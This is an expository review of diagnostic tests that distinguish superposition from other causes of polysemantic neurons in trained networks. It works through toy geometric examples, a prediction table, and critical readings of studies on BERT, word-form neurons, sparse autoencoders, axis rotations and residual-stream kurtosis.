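# Diagnostic tests that separate superposition from other sources of polysemanticity in trained networks

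## Polysemantic neurons and the competing explanations for them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of m numbers, called its activations, where m is the layer's width. The whole list is an activation vector, which is a point in the layer's activation space, a space with one dimension for each number. In the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard building block of image and language models, each number is the activation of one neuron.

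To work out what a trained network has learned, people often begin with single neurons, looking for what the inputs that strongly activate each neuron have in common. Sometimes those inputs clearly share one property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. Often, though, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated properties of the input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reproduces a well-known example from earlier work, a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to the bodies of cars. Neurons that respond to only one property are called monosemantic, and Elhage and colleagues report that they seem rare in large language models.

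Polysemanticity is an obstacle to explaining a network one neuron at a time. Superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, and is so prominent that the two terms are easily confused. In its usual form, the hypothesis holds that a network represents more properties of the input than a layer has dimensions by letting them share neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* already distinguished the two terms, describing superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Several other causes would produce neurons that look the same.

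### Features, directions and decoders

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog". The number of features in a layer, d, is usually unknown for a trained network. Features are hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of a representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Polysemanticity is still clear in some cases. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) notes that if the inputs are independent random variables that do not interact in the process that generates the data, a neuron that mixes them is indisputably polysemantic. Trained networks rarely have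 such clean inputs, and some of the disagreements below are about what counts as a feature.

The simplest account of how a layer represents features gives each one a direction in activation space. If the features have values f₁, f₂ and so on, and their directions are the vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, then the activation vector h is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … , with one term for each of the d features.

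The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents its features in this way, at least approximately. The features can be complicated functions of the input. For example, a network may need many layers to work out whether a text is in French. Only the step from the feature values to the activation vector has to be linear.

A decoder does the reverse, estimating feature values from an activation vector. The simplest decoder for the first feature takes the inner product of h with w₁ (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results). If w₁ has length one and is orthogonal (at right angles) to all the other directions, this returns f₁ exactly. If another feature's direction overlaps with w₁, the result also contains a share of that feature's value, called interference. Interference appears only when the other feature is active, so it depends heavily on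 how often features are active. A feature is sparse if its value is zero on most inputs. A feature for Lisbon would be sparse because most sentences do not mention Lisbon.

In toy models, researchers choose the features and can read their directions off the weights. In trained networks they have to estimate both, and two tools are common. A probe is a small model, trained on labeled examples, that predicts one property from the activations, so it can only find properties that someone thought to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a long list of directions, usually more than m, and tries to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each learned unit, called a latent, is an estimate of a feature and can be a poor one. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that an SAE can score well on the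 usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

In some layers, there is no reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the start of a language model. If every embedding were multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next set of weights undid the change, the model would behave identically, but every coordinate would have a different meaning. The hidden layer of an MLP is different because an activation function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero, is applied to each neuron separately. This gives the neuron axes a special role, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis gives features some reason to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

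### Three codes in a plane

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a very small network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones along orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it began to store the extra ones along overlapping directions. This showed that superposition can happen in a trained network, though this one was tiny and its features were synthetic. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks.

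Polysemantic neurons alone cannot show whether a network uses superposition, as a layer with two neurons helps illustrate. We can draw the neurons as the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, ignoring the activation function for now. If one feature lies along each axis, each neuron responds to only one feature and is therefore monosemantic.

If the two feature directions are turned by 45 degrees and the neurons stay where they are, the horizontal neuron has the activation (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the vertical neuron has (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the layer still holds two features in two dimensions, and because their directions are still at right angles, turning the axes by the same 45 degrees recovers each feature value exactly.

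In the third drawing, five feature directions are spread evenly around the same plane, 72 degrees apart, with the first along the horizontal axis. The horizontal neuron responds to all five features and the vertical neuron to four, so both are again polysemantic. This time, no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own neuron, because there are five features and only two axes. Shi and colleagues use these three drawings to introduce superposition. Scherlis and colleagues used a simpler pair in 2022 to make the same point, that rotated directions and overlapping directions both leave each neuron with input from more than one feature.

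Two dimensions are enough to identify which of the five features is active if only one is. Suppose that one feature has the value 1 and the others are zero. The inner-product decoder returns 1 for the active feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbors and about −0.81 for the two features on the far side. A ReLU removes the negative values. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the small positive ones too, although it also reduces the correct value to 0.69. But suppose that two features that are not neighbors both have the value 1. The decoder then returns 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. After the same subtraction and ReLU, both active features are lost and the inactive one appears active. This code is useful only if such coincidences are rare, which is why sparsity is central to the hypothesis.

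### What counts as superposition

To state the difference between the rotated code and the five-direction code exactly, one needs a definition in terms of feature directions, since the neurons look alike. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, supplied one, and Shi and colleagues adopt it in their survey. Under this definition, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

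1. Interference. For every feature in the set, there is at least one other feature in the set whose direction is not orthogonal to its own.
2. Recoverability. A single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance, ε.

R² measures how well the decoder recovers a feature. It is one minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error on the feature to the feature's variance. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value. The second condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set. With ε set to 0.05, the decoder has to account for at least 95% of each feature's variance.

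The interference condition rules out the rotated code because that code's directions are orthogonal and stay orthogonal under any rotation of the axes. The recoverability condition rules out arrangements in which directions overlap so much that the feature values are lost. It allows any decoder, linear or nonlinear, and whether an arrangement meets the condition can depend on which kind one permits.

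Neither condition mentions the width of the layer, so the definition can hold for a set with no more features than dimensions, as Shi and colleagues point out. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents only two features, whose directions are 60 degrees apart. The inner-product decoder for the first feature returns f₁ + ½f₂, so there is interference. But the two neurons give two equations in two unknowns, and a slightly better linear decoder recovers both features exactly. Both conditions hold, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features.

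The reverse inference is also limited. If an m-dimensional layer has more than m nonzero feature directions, at least two of them must overlap, because the space has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions. But some features may still overlap with no other, and there may be no decoder that can recover them all. "The directions overlap" and "there are more recoverable features than dimensions" are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence. The literature uses "superposition" for both. Elhage and colleagues mean more features than dimensions, while Prieto and colleagues define it by overlap and recovery. Below, "the strong case" means more recoverable features than dimensions, which most of the tests are meant to detect.

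Interference between features makes reconstruction worse in most toy models, but Prieto and colleagues found that it can also help. They trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, and their directions in the trained network were aligned, so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other correctly. This effect was strongest when the network had very few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. Two directions may therefore overlap because their features occur together in the data, so finding such a pair does not by itself show that unrelated features are competing for space.

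### The rival explanations

The superposition hypothesis claims that a layer's features lie along directions and that the layer has more features than dimensions. Dropping either claim leads to a different explanation of the same polysemantic neurons.

The alternative closest to superposition still represents features as directions, but it has no more features than neurons (d ≤ m). This is the rotated orthogonal code from the picture above, in which the features do not line up with the neurons. Bereska and Gavves list this hypothesis first and note that it is possible even in a privileged basis. Mixing features this way might be useful to the network, for instance because the next step of its computation needs a combination of them. Training might also have stopped at a solution that works well enough. In either case, some rotation of the axes would make every neuron monosemantic.

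Another account is that networks use nonlinear encodings, in which a feature's value is not measured along one fixed direction. A network could signal a cat with an activation near 1 on some neuron and a car with an activation near 2 on the same neuron. The neuron responds to both, but there is no "cat direction" in the usual sense, since moving further along it leads to "car". Elhage and colleagues accept that a network with several layers can use such codes but suspect they are generally inefficient. There is some evidence of curved structure in real models. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and others that found days and months arranged in circles within two-dimensional subspaces of language models. The meaning of those circles is disputed, because Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months from ordinary one-direction features whose co-occurrence follows the calendar.

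Compositional codes are harder to classify, because whether a layer has more features than dimensions depends on whether one counts the parts or the things made from them. Suppose a layer distinguishes 1,000 unrelated names by giving each a ten-digit binary code, with one neuron per digit. Each neuron would be on for roughly half of the names, which have nothing in common apart from that digit. Counting the digits as features gives ten features on ten neurons and no superposition, while counting the names gives 1,000 features in ten dimensions. Treating the names as features even fits the sum given earlier, with each name's code as its direction, as long as only one name is present at a time. Real compositional codes would presumably have more meaningful parts than binary digits, such as a person's nationality or profession, but the same difficulty would arise.

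Neurons can also become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. Lecomte showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen when features overlap by chance at initialization and training strengthens the overlaps, an effect called incidental polysemanticity. Bereska and Gavves mention a related idea, in which noise during training, such as dropout (randomly switching off neurons), spreads one feature over several neurons.

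Incidental polysemanticity does not fit neatly into the two-part definition. If two features end up on the same neuron with opposite signs, their directions overlap as much as possible, with an inner product of −1. If the features are seldom active together, a ReLU decoder can still read both, one from the positive side and one from the negative. Such a pair is in superposition under Prieto and colleagues' definition, even if hundreds of other neurons are idle. The pair is not an instance of the strong case, but a test that detects overlap will still respond to it.

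The neuron's responses may be related, although all of these accounts assume that they are not. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that neurons that appear to combine two concepts are often responding to a shared word form, such as "bank" in its financial and riverside senses. The neuron may also track a single concept that the researcher does not recognize. A neuron that responds to tomatoes, potatoes, tobacco and petunias looks polysemantic to anyone who does not know that all four are nightshades. Bereska and Gavves argue that a network's features need not match human concepts, particularly as models become more capable. No finite search can completely rule out such a concept, since failing to think of a common property does not prove that there is none.

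These explanations call for different analyses. Classical methods such as principal component analysis return at most m directions, which may be enough for a rotated orthogonal code but cannot be enough for the strong case. This limit is the main argument for using SAEs with more latents than dimensions. If the responses share a word form, splitting the neuron into two "concepts" would be a mistake.

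### What each explanation predicts

The table below shows what each explanation predicts in an idealized layer where only that explanation applies. The last column covers both a shared word form and an unrecognized concept. Within a row, cells with the same letter predict the same result, so that test cannot tell those explanations apart. Some cells in the compositional codes column have two letters because the prediction depends on whether one treats the parts or the whole items as the features.

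| Test | Strong superposition | Rotated orthogonal code | Incidental polysemanticity | Nonlinear encoding | Compositional code | One property after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a shared word form or common property | None turns up (a) | None turns up (a) | None turns up (a) | None turns up (a) | A shared part may turn up (b) | One turns up, if the search is good enough (b) |
| Rotate the neuron axes | No rotation isolates every feature (a) | One rotation isolates every feature (b) | No rotation isolates every feature (a) | No rotation isolates every feature (a) | Isolates parts (b), not items (a) | The neuron already isolates the property (c) |
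| Count recoverable features | More than m (a) | At most m (b) | At most m (b) | No fixed prediction | At most m parts (b), possibly more than m items (a) | No fixed prediction |
| Measure inner products between feature directions | Some are nonzero (a) | All are zero (b) | Nonzero for features on one neuron (a) | No single direction to compare | Can be zero for parts (b), nonzero for items (a) | Nonzero, since the supposed features share a component (a) |
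| Ablate one neuron (remove its contribution) | Several features suffer (a) | Several features suffer (a) | Several features suffer (a) | Several features suffer (a) | Several items suffer (a) | Several supposed features suffer (a) |
| Raise one feature's value gradually and follow the activations | Straight line (a) | Straight line (a) | Straight line (a) | Curve or jump (b) | Straight line for a part (a), jump for an item (b) | Straight line (a) |
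| Add SAE latents beyond m and watch the reconstruction error | Keeps shrinking (a) | Hardly changes (b) | Hardly changes (b) | Keeps shrinking, as latents cover the curve piece by piece (a) | Hardly changes if latents match parts (b), shrinks if they match items (a) | No fixed prediction |
| Retrain with more neurons than features | Mixing fades (a) | Mixing can remain (b) | Some mixing remains (b) | Mixing can remain (b) | Mixing can remain (b) | Responses remain (b) |

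The row for ablating a single neuron is the least informative, because every explanation predicts that more than one apparent feature will degrade. An ablation test therefore has to examine the effects in finer detail. Strong superposition makes a unique prediction only in the final row, and testing it requires training a new network, which may not learn the same solution as the old one. Counting comes close to isolating strong superposition, since the only other explanation that gives a count above m is a compositional code read in terms of its items.

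Two tests together separate these explanations better than one. Incidental polysemanticity and strong superposition both produce overlapping feature directions, but only strong superposition requires more features than dimensions. A feature count can't distinguish incidental polysemanticity from a rotated orthogonal code, since neither requires more features than dimensions, but the inner products between feature directions can, because they are zero in the rotated code. Most of these measurements require knowing the feature directions. Researchers know them in a toy model, but in a trained network they have to estimate them with a probe or an SAE, which brings its own assumptions. SAEs in particular decompose activations into sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the format that the superposition hypothesis presupposes.

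A real layer probably won't fit a single column of the table, because the explanations do not exclude one another. Superposition alone can produce a mixture. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, the best use of a limited number of dimensions gives the most important features one each, lets less important features share, and leaves out the least important. The same layer could also contain a few features that collided by chance, a circle for the days of the week, and many neurons that respond to word forms. Even within a single neuron, different responses could have different causes. Bereska and Gavves adopt superposition as a working hypothesis, and the toy models show that it is credible. But Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from the other explanations.

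## Checking that the responses are really unrelated

If the inputs that activate an apparently polysemantic neuron share a property, there is no mixing for superposition or rival explanations to account for, so it makes sense to look for a shared property first. This check also takes fairly little work, since it needs only the neuron's activations on a range of inputs and no estimate of the feature directions.

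Deciding what counts as related is difficult. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, which respond to several things with a shared meaning. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons is faceted, while one that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic. Nobody has a formal definition of "shared meaning", so the line between the two is subjective. It also depends on which concepts the observer has, as the earlier nightshade example shows.

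### Labels read off top-activating examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that labeling a neuron by the inputs that activate it most can be misleading. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model. BERT puts a marker at the start of each input, and the final-layer vector at that marker can serve as a summary of the sentence. The researchers treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

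For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each source alone would have supported a confident label for the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with random directions in the same space. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82%) and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). They showed no sign of finding neurons more coherent than random directions, but the samples are small enough that the true rates for the two could differ by up to about 20 percentage points either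 way.

The geometry of the space seems to be the main explanation. BERT tends to place similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often close together and alike. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the same direction picks out a different neighborhood in each. The annotators also contributed, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

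Labels based on top examples can therefore wrongly count a neuron as either monosemantic or polysemantic. Neuron 221 may look like a monosemantic song detector to a researcher who uses one collection, but polysemantic to one who pools several and finds songs, dates and pockets. Neither result shows much about what the network uses the neuron for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly concludes that top-activating examples cannot identify a network's basic units without other methods, partly because they give only correlational evidence.

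Some labels are still useful. BERT's sentence summary also differs from the hidden layer of an MLP, where most claims about polysemantic neurons apply. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes SAEs trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports a manual inspection of 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE latents. The neurons were significantly less interpretable than the latents and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Inspection can evidently distinguish some sets of directions from others, so the useful evidence is a comparison with a baseline.

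Even then, an interpretability score needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at random values and still obtained a score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The choice of score also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that a correlation computed on top-activating and random inputs failed one of its sanity checks, while the F1 score passed. F1 combines how often a label is right when it applies with how many of the neuron's responses it covers.

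### Separating word form from meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa tested for one shared property, the word itself. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which human annotators tagged words with their senses, to choose 407 English nouns and verbs that each have two clearly different senses. They compared sentence pairs that varied in whether the two sentences shared a target word and whether they shared a sense.

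| Condition | Word | Sense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | Same | Same | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (finance) |
| SD | Same | Different | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river) |
| DS | Different | Same | "bank" (finance) and "lender" |
| DD | Different | Different | "bank" (finance) and "violin" |

For each sentence, they recorded the activation vector of the MLP hidden layer at the target word. They compared the vectors in three ways:

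- Cosine similarity is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.
- Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one. A neuron counts as active if the size of its activation is above the median for that sentence. About half of the neurons are therefore active every time, and two unrelated sets would score about one third.
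- Magnitude divergence is the average difference in activation among the neurons active in both sentences, so a higher value means less similarity.

If the neurons respond mainly to meaning, DS pairs should be more similar than SD pairs. If they respond mainly to word form, the order should reverse. Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the comparison with the lexical contribution ratio:

R_lex = (SD − DS) / (SS − DD)

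Each symbol stands for the average overlap in that condition. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model tested, the cosine similarity averaged over layers was 0.117 for SD pairs and 0.076 for DS pairs, and R_lex was 0.45. The numerator of R_lex is 0.041, so the full range from DD to SS must be roughly 0.041 / 0.45 = 0.091.

Suppose that sharing a word adds an amount w to the similarity and sharing a sense adds an amount s. Then SD − DS is w − s, and SS − DD is w + s. Their ratio, R_lex, is therefore the word's share of the range minus the sense's share. A value of 0.45 gives the word 72.5% of the range, not 45%, and the sense 27.5%, or about 0.066 and 0.025 in cosine similarity. This split assumes that the two contributions add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in every model, which they consider small, but 0.04 would be a large part of a range of 0.091.

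The direction of the result is better supported than the exact split. SD pairs overlapped more than DS pairs in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same direction when they tested 20 nouns in modern Wikipedia text on three of the models. In GPT-2, R_lex fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as one would expect if the network gradually resolves which sense is meant.

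The setup probably favors word form, because seven of the nine models process text from left to right, so their activations at the target word cannot reflect anything that comes after it. In "the bank approved the loan", the words that settle the meaning of "bank" come too late to affect its activations. R_lex fell more steeply with depth in BERT and ELECTRA, which process text in both directions, although SD pairs still overlapped more.

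The models also receive word identity as input, so Ait Hou and Hwa computed R_lex from the word embeddings alone as a control. GPT-2's embeddings gave 0.713, compared with 0.735 for its first MLP layer and 0.629 for its second. BERT and ELECTRA were already below their embedding values in the first layer. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the networks do more than inherit the effect from the embeddings, but their figures support this only for the first layer of the left-to-right models. A simpler reading is that the networks start with word identity and represent it less strongly in later layers.

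### Word form in individual neurons

Overlap between whole activation vectors does not show what any one neuron does, so Ait Hou and Hwa defined a sense selectivity index (SSI) for each neuron. The SSI is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two senses of a word, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They called a neuron sense-selective if its SSI was above 2 and sense-blind if it was below 0.5, provided that its activation was above the median. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective in any layer of the four smallest models.

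A low SSI alone does not show that a neuron detects a particular word, since a neuron that tracks sentence length would also fail to distinguish the word's senses. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore searched separately, without using the sense labels, for "form detectors", which are neurons that respond consistently to one word and differently to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

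The 67.3% is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for neurons in general, which the paper does not report. Each sense had only 5 to 15 sentences. With ten per sense and roughly normal activations, a neuron with no preference would have an SSI below 0.5 about 70% of the time. The form detectors' result is consistent with no preference, but the same might be true of most other neurons.

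Probes gave a sharper contrast. A probe trained on the sense-selective neurons identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 41.9% for sense-blind neurons and 68.9% for random ones. All three groups identified the word about 85% of the time. Some of the difference in sense accuracy comes from the selection method, because the neurons were already sorted by SSI, a measure of how well they separate the senses.

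Ait Hou and Hwa also ablated each group, replacing its activations at the target word with their average over the dataset. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly. The figures below are for GPT-2, with 53 words and 142 neurons per group.

| Neurons ablated | Change on sense-A sentences | Change on sense-B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
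| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating sense-selective neurons mainly harmed predictions for the matching sense, while ablating sense-blind neurons had little effect on predictions for either sense. This supports the claim that the sense-blind neurons are not storing two separate meanings. But the effects were small, and ablating random neurons changed perplexity on sense-A sentences more than ablating the sense-A neurons did, though in the opposite direction. The contrast was also weaker in larger models. Ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

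### Word form in sparse autoencoders

SAE latents do not always separate the senses of a word, even though SAEs are meant to separate the concepts that neurons mix. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the latents active for a given polysemous word responded to both senses with similar strength. In GPT-2, 15 to 34 latents were typically active per word. Increasing the size of the SAE from 32,000 latents to 128,000 made little difference. The share rose from 17.7% to 22.4% in one layer and fell from 28.9% to 25.9% in another.

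Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, ran a related test on GPT-2, checking whether the most active SAE latent for a word changed when the word's meaning changed. Accuracy generally rose with the number of latents but eventually leveled off, and SAEs on deeper layers separated meanings better. The two studies are compatible if 32,000 latents were enough to reach the plateau.

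The network may really use the word "bank" as a feature, so a latent that responds to both of its senses is not necessarily a failure of the SAE. But not every sense-blind latent represents a word. Ait Hou and Hwa highlight one that responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes lexical form, but these words have no form in common, so the latent could track something broader, such as a grammatical property. The 18–36% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of active latents that represent particular words.

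### How much apparent polysemanticity the correction removes

Ait Hou and Hwa report one figure for pairs of inputs and another for neurons, and the two are easy to confuse. Among neurons flagged by a standard polysemanticity score, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. Correcting the score for word form in GPT-2 removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6, and 10.4% averaged over layers.

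The 57% is a share of input pairs, while the 6.5–10.4% is a share of neurons. A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" and both senses of "plant" produces many same-word pairs, yet it still responds to two unrelated words. The 57% also depends on how many same-word pairs were available. About 60% of all the sentence pairs in the study share a word by design, and against that baseline 57% would be no more than chance. Without the SS pairs, the baseline is about 43%.

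The smaller figure is the better estimate of how many neurons change category, though it depends on the correction. Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted a penalty from each form detector's score and counted only the top 50 neurons per word, about 1.6% of the layer. They call the result a conservative lower bound.

They also tried to remove word form from the activations. For each of 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activation vector from the word's own, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 of these directions, under 1% of the dimensions, reduced R_lex by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B, another language model. The gap between SD and DS pairs fell by more, about 61% and 66%, and removing 50 directions reversed it.

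The removed directions came from differences between words and their synonyms, so removing them should make synonyms look more alike almost by construction. The reported numbers also conflict. Ait Hou and Hwa write that the similarity of SD pairs rose slightly and that of DS pairs fell, which would widen the gap between them, but their table shows the gap shrinking by about the same amount. The signs may be reversed, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence that word form occupies a small, removable part of activation space.

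### From word form to superposition

A neuron that responds to the word "bank" regardless of its meaning is monosemantic for the word form, so its response to both the financial and river senses is not evidence of superposition.

The layer could still have superposition, because word forms can be features too. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 3,072 neurons in each MLP hidden layer, so a layer that represents the current word cannot have a separate neuron for every word. The words may share neurons through superposition, or the layer may represent them as combinations of reusable parts.

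Overlap that remains after removing word form isn't necessarily superposition either. Ait Hou and Hwa call this small remainder genuine superposition in their overview figure, but they conclude only that researchers must separate out the lexical signal before attributing the rest to compression. Two sentences might still activate the same neurons because their target words are both verbs or because the sentences share a topic. A rotated orthogonal code, incidental polysemanticity or any of the other rival mechanisms could also produce the overlap.

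The corrected score also requires sense labels, which exist for few datasets. Ait Hou and Hwa tried to find the word-form directions without labels by replacing the synonyms with nearest neighbors among GPT-2's token embeddings. The resulting subspace had an overlap of 0.19–0.25 with the original, well above the random baseline of 0.026 but far from a full match. They cite an estimate that over 80% of frequent English words are polysemous, but many puzzling neurons respond to different words altogether, or to images. The correction doesn't apply to these neurons, such as one that fires for dice and poetry, because there is no shared word to correct for.

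## Rotating the neuron axes

A neuron may fire for both dice and poetry only because its layer's features, though orthogonal, are not aligned with the neurons. Rotating the axes would then give each feature its own axis. If the layer has more features than dimensions, no rotation can do this for all of them, so searching for such a rotation is a test for superposition.

Researchers have also used rotations to test whether the neuron axes are special compared with random ones. Most of the experiments address this question, but it does not bear directly on superposition. Special axes can still mix features, and axes that look arbitrary may need only a rotation to isolate every feature. The question that bears directly on superposition is whether some set of axes isolates every feature.

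### What a rotation preserves

A rotation multiplies each activation vector h by a matrix Q that leaves all inner products unchanged. The angles between feature directions therefore stay the same, and so does the interference between features. Every feature also remains equally recoverable, because if a linear decoder reads a feature by taking the inner product of h with a vector v, the inner product of Qh with Qv gives the same number. A rotation changes only which features contribute to each coordinate, so it can create or remove polysemanticity without affecting either condition in the definition of superposition.

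Rotating recorded activations does not change the network. Rotating activations inside the network does not change its output either, provided the next layer reverses the rotation before doing anything else. But a rotation applied before an elementwise activation function changes what the network computes, even if a later step reverses it. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. They normally output 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become √2 and 0, which the ReLU does not change. Reversing the rotation then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

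### Comparing neurons with random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that neuron axes were no better than random axes for inspecting a layer. They compared the held-out images that most strongly activated individual neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer, using a network trained to recognize handwritten digits and AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. In the digit network, one neuron seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left.

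They judged the images by eye and gave no score. The later BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how easily people find patterns in the top examples for random directions, so these visual judgments are weak evidence that the two kinds of direction are equivalent.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgment by eye with a count. They collected images in which people had labeled objects, parts, materials, colors and other concepts, usually pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. For each concept, they then divided the area where these regions overlapped the labeled ones by the total area the two covered together. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result was above 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

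They applied this to the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. A random rotation reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%. When they rotated the axes gradually, the number fell as the rotation increased. The extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports significant drops for AlexNets trained on two other datasets.

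This is good evidence that AlexNet's neuron axes are special, but it doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic. Bau and colleagues kept only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron that responds to lamps and dogs could count as a lamp detector. The 4% overlap threshold was also lenient.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing single neurons from image classifiers had more class-specific effects than removing randomly rotated directions, but that the difference in overall accuracy was small.

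### Kurtosis in the residual stream

AlexNet's ReLUs make its neuron axes a privileged basis. Transformers also have a residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. No elementwise activation function acts on the stream, so its coordinates should be arbitrary, like those of word embeddings.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a list of numbers z with average μ,

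kurtosis = [average of (z − μ)⁴] / [average of (z − μ)²]².

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A list in which most numbers are near zero and a few are very large has a much higher kurtosis. Some researchers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah computed the kurtosis of the coordinates of each activation vector, then averaged it over many tokens. If every feature lies along a random direction, each contributes a roughly Gaussian spread of values to the coordinates. The sum of these contributions is also roughly Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be about 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

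The high kurtosis values show that some of the stream's axes are special, but a few coordinates can produce such values. In a typical layer, only 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates ever exceeded 6 in magnitude, the threshold for an outlier. If 1,279 coordinates had a Gaussian spread and one was 20 times their typical size, the kurtosis would be about 74, and the other 1,279 could still be arbitrary mixtures of features. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out features that line up with the axes, because, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah point out, those features could themselves have Gaussian values.

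### Removing or moving the special axes

To find out what made the axes special, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah changed the parts of the model that treat coordinates differently. They replaced layer normalization, which rescales the stream, with a version that works the same way in any rotated basis, but the heavy tails remained. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers that read it. These models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in.

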